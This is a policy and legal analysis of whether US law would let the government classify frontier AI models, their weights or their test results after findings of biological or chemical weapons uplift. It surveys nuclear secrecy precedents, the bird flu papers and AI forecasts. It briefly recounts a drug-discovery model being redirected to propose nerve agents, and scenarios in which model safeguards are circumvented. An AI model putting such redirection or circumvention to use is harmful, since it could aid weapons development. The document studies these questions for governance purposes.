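# Biological and chemical weapons uplift findings as a trigger for classifying frontier AI models

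## What it would mean to classify an AI model

Classification is a government's legal decision to make information secret, so that only people with official approval may see it. The United States classifies information such as war plans, intelligence sources and nuclear weapon designs. Since May 2025, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have repeatedly announced that a new model might give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. In some earlier forecasts, governments responded to such news by classifying the model, the research behind it or the test results.

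In the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, the law as of December 2026 mostly does not allow the government to classify a company's own finding that its model could help make a biological weapon, as long as the finding stays inside the company. The government quite possibly could classify the finding if the company did the work for the government, or if a government laboratory repeated the test. If the finding concerned a nuclear weapon, the law would allow classification from the start. These differences come from rules that officials and legislators wrote for documents, bombs and patents, and the rules fit some parts of an AI system much better than others.

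### What a company's test can show

These tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources such as a search engine. In the simplest design, researchers set two groups the same task, give one group the model, leave the other with the internet, and compare the results. Uplift therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the model. Novice uplift is the gain for people with basic scientific training, as opposed to experts. A model can produce uplift without containing any secret facts, by finding, sorting and explaining public material. That makes it hard to fit into secrecy law, which mostly deals with particular pieces of information.

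Developers turn such results into what can be called a high-risk designation, a statement that a model has reached, or cannot be shown to be below, a dangerous-capability level in the company's own safety policy. They usually publish it in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. The company writes the policy, runs the tests and makes the designation, and none of this changes anyone's legal position under US secrecy law. The US government has a separate designation based on cyber capabilities. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

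Under the clause "cannot be shown to be below", a company may make a high-risk designation either because its tests found substantial uplift or because they failed to rule it out. An official seeking classification would have a stronger case if the tests found uplift, since US rules call for the official to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

### Weights, research, test results and outputs

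"Classifying a model" could mean at least four things, with very different consequences.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. If the government classified them, the company could in principle keep selling access, because customers can use the model without seeing its weights. But every engineer who handled the weights would need government approval, and every data centre that stored them would have to meet the rules for classified material. That would be very hard for a company with a worldwide cloud business. Classifying an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would come too late to recall the existing copies.

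Training research covers the algorithms, data choices and methods that developers use to build a model. Classifying it would stop papers and conference talks and restrict what researchers could take to a new employer. Most of this research isn't specific to biology, so a rule broad enough to hold back a dangerous capability would also hold back work on improving models at everything else. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) treat research separately from model releases because screening a release deals with a model's engineering, while classification would deal with the scientific discoveries behind it. Citing nuclear secrecy law as the precedent, they sketch a scheme in which certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research, even when private researchers did the work, and the researchers could publish once the government declassified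 it. They expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional.

Evaluation results are the findings of tests for dangerous capabilities, including the questions, scores and thresholds. A government could classify these and leave the model on sale to the public. Only officials and a few approved employees would then know the model's measured dangers, and outside scientists could not check the measurements. There is still a serious case for some secrecy, because a good set of test questions may show an attacker which steps are hard. The US government already takes this approach in related fields. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence, directs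 agencies to write standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels".

Outputs are the text, code or designs that a model produces on request. They are the hardest to fit into ordinary classification because officials cannot review an output before the model generates it. A government could only declare a whole subject secret in advance and require the company to filter out outputs about it.

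### The ownership condition in Executive Order 13526

Most classification in the United States rests on a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, issued new procedures under the order in August 2026. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes the order as defining the classification rules.

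An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and the officials they name.
2. The US government owns the information, has produced it or had it produced, or has it under its control.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
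4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A finding about biological weapons would fall within the order's list of subjects, which includes "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction" and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. An official could probably describe the damage too, at least if the test found large uplift. The obstacle is the ownership condition, because a company that trains a model with its own money, tests it with its own staff and stores the results on its own servers has produced nothing that the government owns or controls. The order's definition of "information" includes the same condition, so purely private knowledge does not count as information under the order.

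Private work can meet that condition in several ways. The most obvious is a contract, because what a company makes for an agency is "produced for" the government. The White House order also covers contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe should be classified. They must protect it and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. NSPM-11 allows national security agencies to customise commercial models or develop their own AI, and weights that an agency owned would seem to meet the condition easily.

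Even then, officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, or use classification to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified, which would weigh against classifying a finding that uplift could not be ruled out. Secrecy normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, with an exception for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

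Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if combining them reveals an additional association that meets the order's standards. This provision seems to fit the worry that language models could assemble public information about biology into something useful to an attacker. But the compilation must still meet the ownership condition.

The order's sanctions are also limited to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. A company with no such tie to the government is not subject to them, although the criminal law on defence secrets could still apply.

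### Nuclear data, and the missing counterpart for biology

Nuclear weapons information is classified under different rules, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they predict secret AI. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and its legal basis today is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* applies the category to "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies regardless of who owns or produced the data. Only the government can remove data from the category, and the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162* lets it do so once it finds that publication would pose no undue risk to the common defence and security.

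Lawyers call the result "born secret," meaning that the law treats the information as classified from the moment anyone creates it, without an official deciding so. The government relied on this doctrine in *United States v. Progressive*, its 1979 suit to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a government booklet for people who handle old records, says the rule is this strict because nuclear weapons have been seen since 1945 as so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread called for extraordinary measures.

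In practice the doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests. Under the Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition is presumed classified until the department's director of classification reviews it. But for information generated privately without a government contract, the rules require a written determination by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who cannot delegate the task. The department must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, the notice need not reveal any details. The government can therefore classify a private nuclear design it has never owned, but it is unclear how the two provisions fit together or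 what status the design has between its creation and the determination.

This rule comes closer than any other US rule to fitting a model's outputs. If a chatbot produced a workable weapon design that nobody had published, the words "all data" would seem to cover it, even if no human had ever written it down.

Congress has passed no such statute for biological or chemical weapons. The Energy Department's list of the legal categories of classified information includes three that rest on a statute, and all three are nuclear. Everything else, including secret government work on pathogens and nerve agents, is classified under the executive order and is therefore subject to the ownership condition. A biologist in a private laboratory, or an AI model in a private data centre, can produce knowledge about a biological weapon that no US official has the power to classify.

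### Patent applications

The government can also impose secrecy on private work when an inventor applies for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 provides two procedures, both set out in U.S. Code section 181, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy and withhold the patent if the head of the interested agency thinks publication might harm national security. If the government has no such interest but the Commissioner thinks disclosure might be harmful, the Commissioner first shows the application to the defence and atomic energy authorities. An order made during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, unless the Commissioner lifts it earlier on notice from the agencies. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and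 Filing Applications in Foreign Country* also provides a right to compensation, a penalty, and a licence requirement for filing abroad.

The Act can cover biology because it has no list of subjects. Its weakness for controlling AI is that it depends on a patent application. People don't generally patent model weights, and a developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret never submits it to the Commissioner.

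### Secrecy without classification

Much information about AI is already hard to obtain, but almost none of it is classified. The difference matters to anyone checking whether a forecast about classification has come true, because several other ways of restricting information can look like classification from the outside.

Export controls come closest to classification. They require a licence before someone sends a listed item or technical data abroad, or shares it with foreigners. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) distinguishes them from patent secrecy, placing technical publications, manuals and software under the export laws of the State and Commerce Departments. Export controls can still stop publication at home. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written.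 As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper about it, although neither was classified. Bernstein sued and won in the district court. The US government's 2026 order, issued after findings about cyber capabilities, was also an export measure.

Confidentiality agreements bind only the people who sign them. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure and intellectual-property protection when a developer gives the government early access to a model under its voluntary framework. Those terms mainly keep the company's secrets from leaking through the government, which is the reverse of what classification does.

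A company can also withhold information voluntarily. It may decline to release weights or cut the details of a biology test from a system card, and it may change its mind the next week. Voluntary secrecy can have large effects. Mark and Scher recall that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to hold back papers in 1940, before the state had imposed any secrecy on them. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But voluntary secrecy lasts only while everyone who knows the result agrees to it, and a rival who finds the same thing independently has no duty to keep it secret.

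### One report, before and after the government sees it

Suppose a company's red team, the staff who try to get harmful help out of a model, spends two months testing a new system and writes a report. Most of the report is about biology, but one chapter records what the model produced when testers asked about nuclear weapons. An appendix describes a new method of grading answers, which the company hopes to patent. No government agency funded the work.

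Executive Order 13526 does not apply to the report while it stays in the company. The biology chapters deal with a subject the order lists, and disclosing them might do damage, but the government neither owns nor controls them, so an official who read about the tests in a newspaper could not classify the results. However, if the nuclear chapter contains data that fall within the Atomic Energy Act's definition, the Secretary of Energy can classify those data in writing, even if the company objects. The government cannot impose a secrecy order on the grading method until the company applies for a patent on it, and any order would then cover only the invention, not the rest of the report.

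Now the company sends the report to a government laboratory under a nondisclosure agreement. Whether this puts the biology chapters "under the control" of the government is unclear, because Executive Order 13526 does not define control. An earlier order on the same subject, Executive Order 12958, defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. By that definition, a report that a company originated does not come under government control merely because the government holds a copy. A government lawyer could argue for a wider meaning now that the definition is gone. Even if that argument succeeded for the laboratory's copy, nothing in the order seems to require the company to secure its own.

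The laboratory then repeats the biology tests with its own experts and finds that the model helps more than the company thought. These results are government information from the start, and an official with classification authority can classify them the same day. If the laboratory shares them with approved employees of the company, those employees cannot simply add them to the next edition of the report, because under the White House order a document that paraphrases or restates classified information is also classified. It would be sensible to keep the laboratory's findings in a separate classified addendum, which the order recommends when the classified part is small. If the laboratory had paid the company to run the second round of tests, the company's results would count as "produced for" the government, and the company could lose the right to publish them.

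Sharing changes little for the rest of the report. The nuclear chapter could already be classified. The patent appendix moves to the faster track only if the government acquires a property interest in the grading method, for instance because laboratory staff helped invent it. The company may still publish its original biology scores in the system card, unless it has signed an agreement not to. It cannot publish the laboratory's higher scores, so the public could see only the more reassuring results.

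## How dangerous biology and chemistry were handled before AI

Long before anyone tested a chatbot for weapons uplift, governments had to decide how to handle findings from outside government that looked useful for weapons. The United States went to court to stop a magazine article in the best-known nuclear case. In the best-known biological case, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave some details out of papers and then changed its mind, while the Dutch government demanded an export licence for one of the papers. When a small company showed in 2022 that drug-discovery software could propose nerve agents, officials asked for briefings. As far as is publicly known, governments did not classify any of the biological or chemical findings in these cases.

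### United States v. Progressive

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. With the Energy Department's permission, he visited weapons plants and interviewed employees over six months, and he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He never had access to classified weapons documents, though someone may have leaked him a classified idea.

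A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors to drop the article and, when they refused, sent it to the department. In March 1979 the department asked a federal court to block publication. Its lawyers relied on the born-secret doctrine, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had worked everything out himself. The magazine's lawyers answered that the information was already public, that the Atomic Energy Act did not authorise a prior restraint, and that the Act was unconstitutional if it did.

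Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order and then, later that month, a preliminary injunction. The government had argued that publication would substantially raise the risk of more countries getting thermonuclear weapons, or getting them sooner, but not that the danger was immediate. Warren accepted this because a mistaken ruling against the government, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is probably the closest a US court has come to approving secrecy for private work because of a catastrophic but uncertain harm, though it is one trial judge's reasoning.

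The secret came out during the lawsuit. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with detailed bomb-design information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that it had declassified the report by accident, and Warren agreed that this did not make it public. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's own court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right, which nobody could have learned from open sources. Then Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, wrote to a senator explaining what he had deduced from public material, and sent copies to newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government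 dropped its case as moot, and Morland's article came out in the November issue.

The injunction lasted six months. Because the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, no higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Many analysts expected the Supreme Court to strike the doctrine down if it heard the case. An official who wanted a similar rule for biology could therefore cite an injunction, but not a ruling upheld on appeal.

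The doctrine didn't spread much either. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency worried about academic work on encryption, and its director, Bobby Ray Inman, convened a panel that considered asking Congress for new powers. The agency concluded that Congress would not pass such a law, and instead asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review. This lasted about a decade, until civilian use of encryption grew too large for it.

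### Directive 189 and the choice between secret and open

The government eventually committed itself to openness in university science. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet bloc was drawing military technology from American research. Physics Today reported that they used export controls and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open publication accounted for only a small part of the leakage.

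In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work. The agency should decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and should review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, except where a statute provides for it.

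This leaves few options between classifying research and keeping it open. A later Pentagon memo, quoted by the First Amendment Coalition, called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when fundamental research needs control. However, Physics Today pointed out that the periodic reviews let an agency classify a project already under way, and the exception for statutes leaves room for export controls.

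The directive does little for AI companies, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result with a less dangerous hybrid virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

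US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board could give advice but had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. This time, after more than five weeks of argument, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. At least one member who disliked redaction on principle supported it because the experiments looked too easy to repeat.

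*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* points out that the board never meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. But nobody had a system for sharing them selectively. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country where the virus circulated, and then stop the recipients from passing the data on. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how selective release failed. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board in March 2012 that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up quickly. "The government hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it," said Paul Keim, the board's acting chair. Redaction also threatened a new international agreement on sharing flu samples, because officials in places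 such as Indonesia took it to mean that the Americans were withholding the results.

The board had to choose between full publication and none. At the end of March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific corrections.

Logistics was only part of the reason for the reversal. In February, Fouchier and Kawaoka told a World Health Organization meeting that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to the ferrets, a point many people had missed. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help with surveillance and vaccine planning. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that existing surveillance was too weak to make quick use of the data. Both groups called for a secure way to share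 sensitive results with people who need them, so the vote is weak evidence that the board had come to think such information harmless.

Classifying the papers would have made the sharing problem worse by shutting out most of the foreign health officials the board wanted to reach. It would also have come late, after NIH had let the projects run openly and Fouchier had announced his result abroad. The board received a classified security briefing before it voted, but the papers stayed unclassified.

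### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no equivalent of the NSABB. Edith Schippers, the health minister, told parliament in March 2012 that she was uncomfortable about having to look to an American board, and that the options still ranged from full publication to none. According to the record of that debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), a member had earlier asked for a list of other licensed research on dangerous microbes, and the government had refused to publish one, citing state security, even though it was now considering letting Fouchier publish his methods.

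Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's H5N1 paper but had no law designed for that, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to European export controls, which are meant to stop the spread of weapons and which exempt fundamental research. Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, thought he could stop publication by refusing a licence, CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Fouchier at first vowed to submit the paper without a licence, which could have meant up to six years in prison, but he eventually applied for one under protest.

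Bleker granted the licence on 27 April. His reasons, quoted in CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), included the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The Dutch could have stopped the paper, but they largely followed the board's non-binding recommendation.

Erasmus sued anyway, on principle. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no grounds for complaint. As in the *Progressive* case, the government won in a trial court and the larger question went unanswered. No Dutch appeals court has decided whether the work counted as fundamental research, or whether a government may require an export licence for a journal article.

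The dispute pushed the US government towards reviewing experiments before funding them. A March 2012 policy required extra scrutiny of federally funded work with any of 15 pathogens and toxins if researchers could expect one of seven worrying effects. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and further review rules followed in 2017 and 2024. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy, like its predecessors, covers only government-funded research, and that reaching private work would take new regulations or a new statute. Classification has a similar limit, since it applies only to information that the government owns or controls.

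### Forty thousand molecules

The first widely discussed case involving AI came from chemistry. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's scientists took a model that proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones, and made it favour toxicity instead. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that in less than six hours the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

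Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and three colleagues published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of the method from readers but not from the journal's reviewers. Spiez approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then made further cuts. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the experiment showed how easily such a model can be redirected, but left open whether the particular molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes often failed at things that looked possible in theory. She thought regulation would be premature without evidence that the software helped with an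 actual weapon.

Officials were interested in the work. Ekins lists a White House briefing in March 2022, a talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials), an invitation from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a phone call from the FBI. He mentions no secrecy order or licence requirement, and he continued to lecture about the work. The government arguably had a stronger claim over this work than over most commercial AI, because NIH grants had supported the company's software. But hiding this one model would have achieved little, since similar open-source programs were easy to get.

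### Why biology did not follow the nuclear model

When alarming biology or chemistry research came from outside government, officials had turned to expert advice, funding conditions and, in the Dutch case, an export licence. In 2023, making AI models secret in response to findings about biological weapons would have been a break with this record. Nuclear secrecy had advantages that biology lacks, which limits the comparison between the two.

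Bird flu research is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons design, partly because of the material. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to make, so a state can guard the material as well as the design. Bird flu viruses turn up in poultry across many countries, and public health depends on those countries sharing samples. Schippers told the Dutch parliament that without the sharing agreement, countries would stop making new viruses available. Data that might help an attacker could also tell a health ministry which mutations to watch for, whereas few people outside a weapons programme need to know how a hydrogen bomb works. The researchers are also scattered. Two groups on different continents reached the ferret result at about the same time, using well-known techniques, and the NSABB expected laboratories around the world to try more such experiments.

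Frontier AI fits the biological side of this comparison only partly. A few companies train the strongest models on expensive hardware that is hard to hide, which makes them a little more like plutonium plants than flu laboratories. A company that keeps its model weights private can also screen users and refuse certain requests. Ekins and his colleagues recommended controls of this sort, including waiting lists and restricted online access. The flu board had wanted something similar for two papers, but no one can screen the readers of a published paper.

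The public record is also biased, because it omits any finding that a government successfully classified. The 2012 US review policy exempted classified research because its results were already controlled, so officials evidently expected some dangerous biology to be secret. The known cases show only how governments behaved once outsiders had the result and wanted to publish it.

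## Forecasts that weapons uplift would bring classification, 2023 to early 2025

From 2023, some people in and around the AI industry began to expect that frontier AI would be classified like nuclear physics rather than handled like bird flu research. Few of them predicted specifically that the government would make a model secret after a test showed that it helped with biological weapons. Those who expected strict secrecy were mostly worried about China, while those who were mostly worried about biological weapons tended to propose milder measures.

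Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites this testimony.

### Secrecy for fear of China

The best-known forecast of secret AI is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most mental work. The last stage would take place in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified intelligence.

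Aschenbrenner's argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought that it would give whichever country had it a decisive military and economic advantage, that Chinese spies could easily steal the companies' weights and research, and that no start-up could be trusted to manage it. The essay mentions biological weapons as one thing a superintelligence might help someone build, but they aren't his reason for the government stepping in. He also imagined that the companies might stay private and work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Officials could then classify what the companies produced under contract.

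*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case, on the grounds that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It also reports that the idea had spread to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs.

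Not much of this had happened by May 2026, when Dubach (2026) scored the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Most of the technical predictions were on course, but the labs had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, to set up such a project. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

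### An official's remark about physics

The most quoted evidence that officials themselves were thinking about secrecy is second-hand. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Biden administration officials that regulating AI models would amount to regulating mathematics. Andreessen described the reply in a July 2024 podcast that the two recorded to explain why they were endorsing Donald Trump. By Andreessen's account, reported by Fortune (2024), the official said that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era and would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction", a reply he said was verbatim.

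The wording has changed with each telling. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, the reply is conditional: the government would do the same to maths or AI if it needed to. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz says he made the argument about mathematics and an unnamed White House official replied, "Yes, we can do that", adding that the government did it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the material is still classified.

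In all three versions, an official believed the government could classify the mathematics behind AI. The versions are much less clear about whether anyone planned to do so, and Horowitz's, the mildest, contains no plan. None of the three mentions biological weapons or gives a date.

There is also no account from the officials Andreessen met. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew who they were or how they remembered the meeting, and that the administration's public measures were less drastic than what he had described. The nearest thing to a denial came in December 2024 from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was responding to a different claim by Andreessen, that officials wanted only a few approved companies to build AI. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden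 admin AI regulation* quotes Altman as saying, "I don't think it's true." The reported exchange did not mention classification.

If an official did say this, they were overstating the government's powers. Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for mathematics, and the National Security Agency had given up on getting one for encryption. The remark makes more sense as a view of what a frightened government could get Congress to pass.

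### Forecasts that start from biological weapons

Wasil and colleagues came closest to describing the findings that developers later reported. They wrote three scenarios to test whether the US government could cope with an AI emergency. In one, a company is about to release the weights of a powerful model when its tests show that the model can help people develop biological weapons. Engineers add safeguards, but some of the company's scientists cannot rule out that someone will get past them. The executives think such fears are overblown and publish the weights anyway. Within a few months someone discovers an inexpensive way around the safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back.

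Wasil and colleagues recommend oversight of releases for this case. The government could prohibit the open release of a model that poses a credible threat to national security, or require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low. The company could still sell access to the model and publish its test results. They reserve measures that resemble classification for another scenario, in which a foreign power steals the weights of a model that can speed up AI research. The measures they discuss include security clearances for key staff, isolated networks, limits on who may see weights and "sensitive algorithmic insights", and even a rule that such research take place in a national laboratory.

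In 2024, researchers at Convergence Analysis, a think tank, described a scenario in which a biological finding leads to something like full secrecy. They argued that the US government would take control of frontier AI gradually, through many separate measures, without buying the companies, and called this "soft nationalization". The possible measures they listed include clearances for researchers and the classification of certain AI research. The scenario, one of three they wrote as illustrations, is set in 2035, when a biotech start-up finds that its AI tool for modelling viruses also makes it easy to design extremely lethal ones. The government buys the start-up, requires clearances for its staff, restricts the technology to government use and bans private research on the technique.

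The authors said they did not consider any of the scenarios likely, and the model is a specialised biology tool, not a general chatbot. But buying the company would satisfy the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526 without any new law, though buying one of the leading AI companies would be extraordinarily expensive.

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put bioterrorism near the centre of its argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and want states to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking AI chips, protecting weights, and getting companies to block malicious use. They say weights need protection "similar to controls on other sensitive information",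 which could include classification but does not require it. They model the blocking of misuse on companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for known pathogens, a commercial practice that is not based on secrecy law.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, outside testers retrain a new model in July 2027 and find it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs towards a biological weapon. The company still releases the model to the public, because it resists misuse as long as it runs on the company's own servers. Government control tightens instead because China steals the weights of an earlier model and officials realise how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Only a small circle of employees and officials know what the strongest internal models can do. *AI 2027* arguably separated dangerous biology findings from secrecy more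 clearly than any other forecast, since it predicted secrecy around a company's internal models but expected that a model with such a finding could still be released.

Legislators who shared the worry also considered measures other than secrecy. Wasil and colleagues mention a bipartisan framework that Senator Mitt Romney and others proposed in 2024 to address biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from AI. It included a possible licensing scheme for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

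None of these forecasts applies born-secret treatment to a biological finding. Mark and Scher's legal paper describes the born-secret mechanism, but for dangerous AI research in general. The prediction that biological uplift would make a model born secret mostly combines separate claims. The trigger comes from people worried about terrorists, and the mechanism comes from people worried about China or thinking about nuclear weapons.

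| Forecast or proposal | Trigger | What becomes secret or restricted | Mechanism | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Race with China for superintelligence | Weights, research and the work itself | Government project, possibly through contracts | 2027–28 |
| Official's remark, as Andreessen and Horowitz tell it | Mathematics "leading in a bad direction" | Areas of AI research | Classification, as with nuclear physics | No date |
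| Wasil and colleagues, open release | Biological capability in a model about to be released | Weights | Ban on release, or proof of safety first | No date |
| Wasil and colleagues, theft | Foreign power after the weights | Weights and research methods | Clearances, isolated networks, national laboratory | No date |
| Convergence Analysis, virus scenario | AI tool that designs lethal viruses | The tool and all research on the technique | Purchase of the company, clearances, research ban | 2035, as an illustration |
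| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists using AI for biological or cyber attacks | Weights | Information security | No date |
| *AI 2027* | Theft by China, and AI speeding up AI research | Capabilities of internal models | Government security staff, restricted circle | 2027 |

### What the government had already set up

Some official steps made the forecasts look more plausible. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. Until the government settled on a definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained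 mainly on biological sequence data.

Companies had to report how they protected their model weights and how their models performed in red-team tests. Until official testing guidance existed, the order required them to include the results of any test they had run on "lowering the barrier to entry for the development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons" by non-state actors. These reporting requirements were binding, although TechCrunch later described the order as a set of voluntary commitments.

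The order's reporting duty was narrow. Wasil and colleagues noted that a developer that noticed a worrying capability outside a formal safety test would not have to tell anyone, and might not have to act even on a result it did report. The order also didn't classify the reports, which the Defense Production Act protects as confidential business information. The government probably could not have classified a company's results just because it held a copy.

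In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

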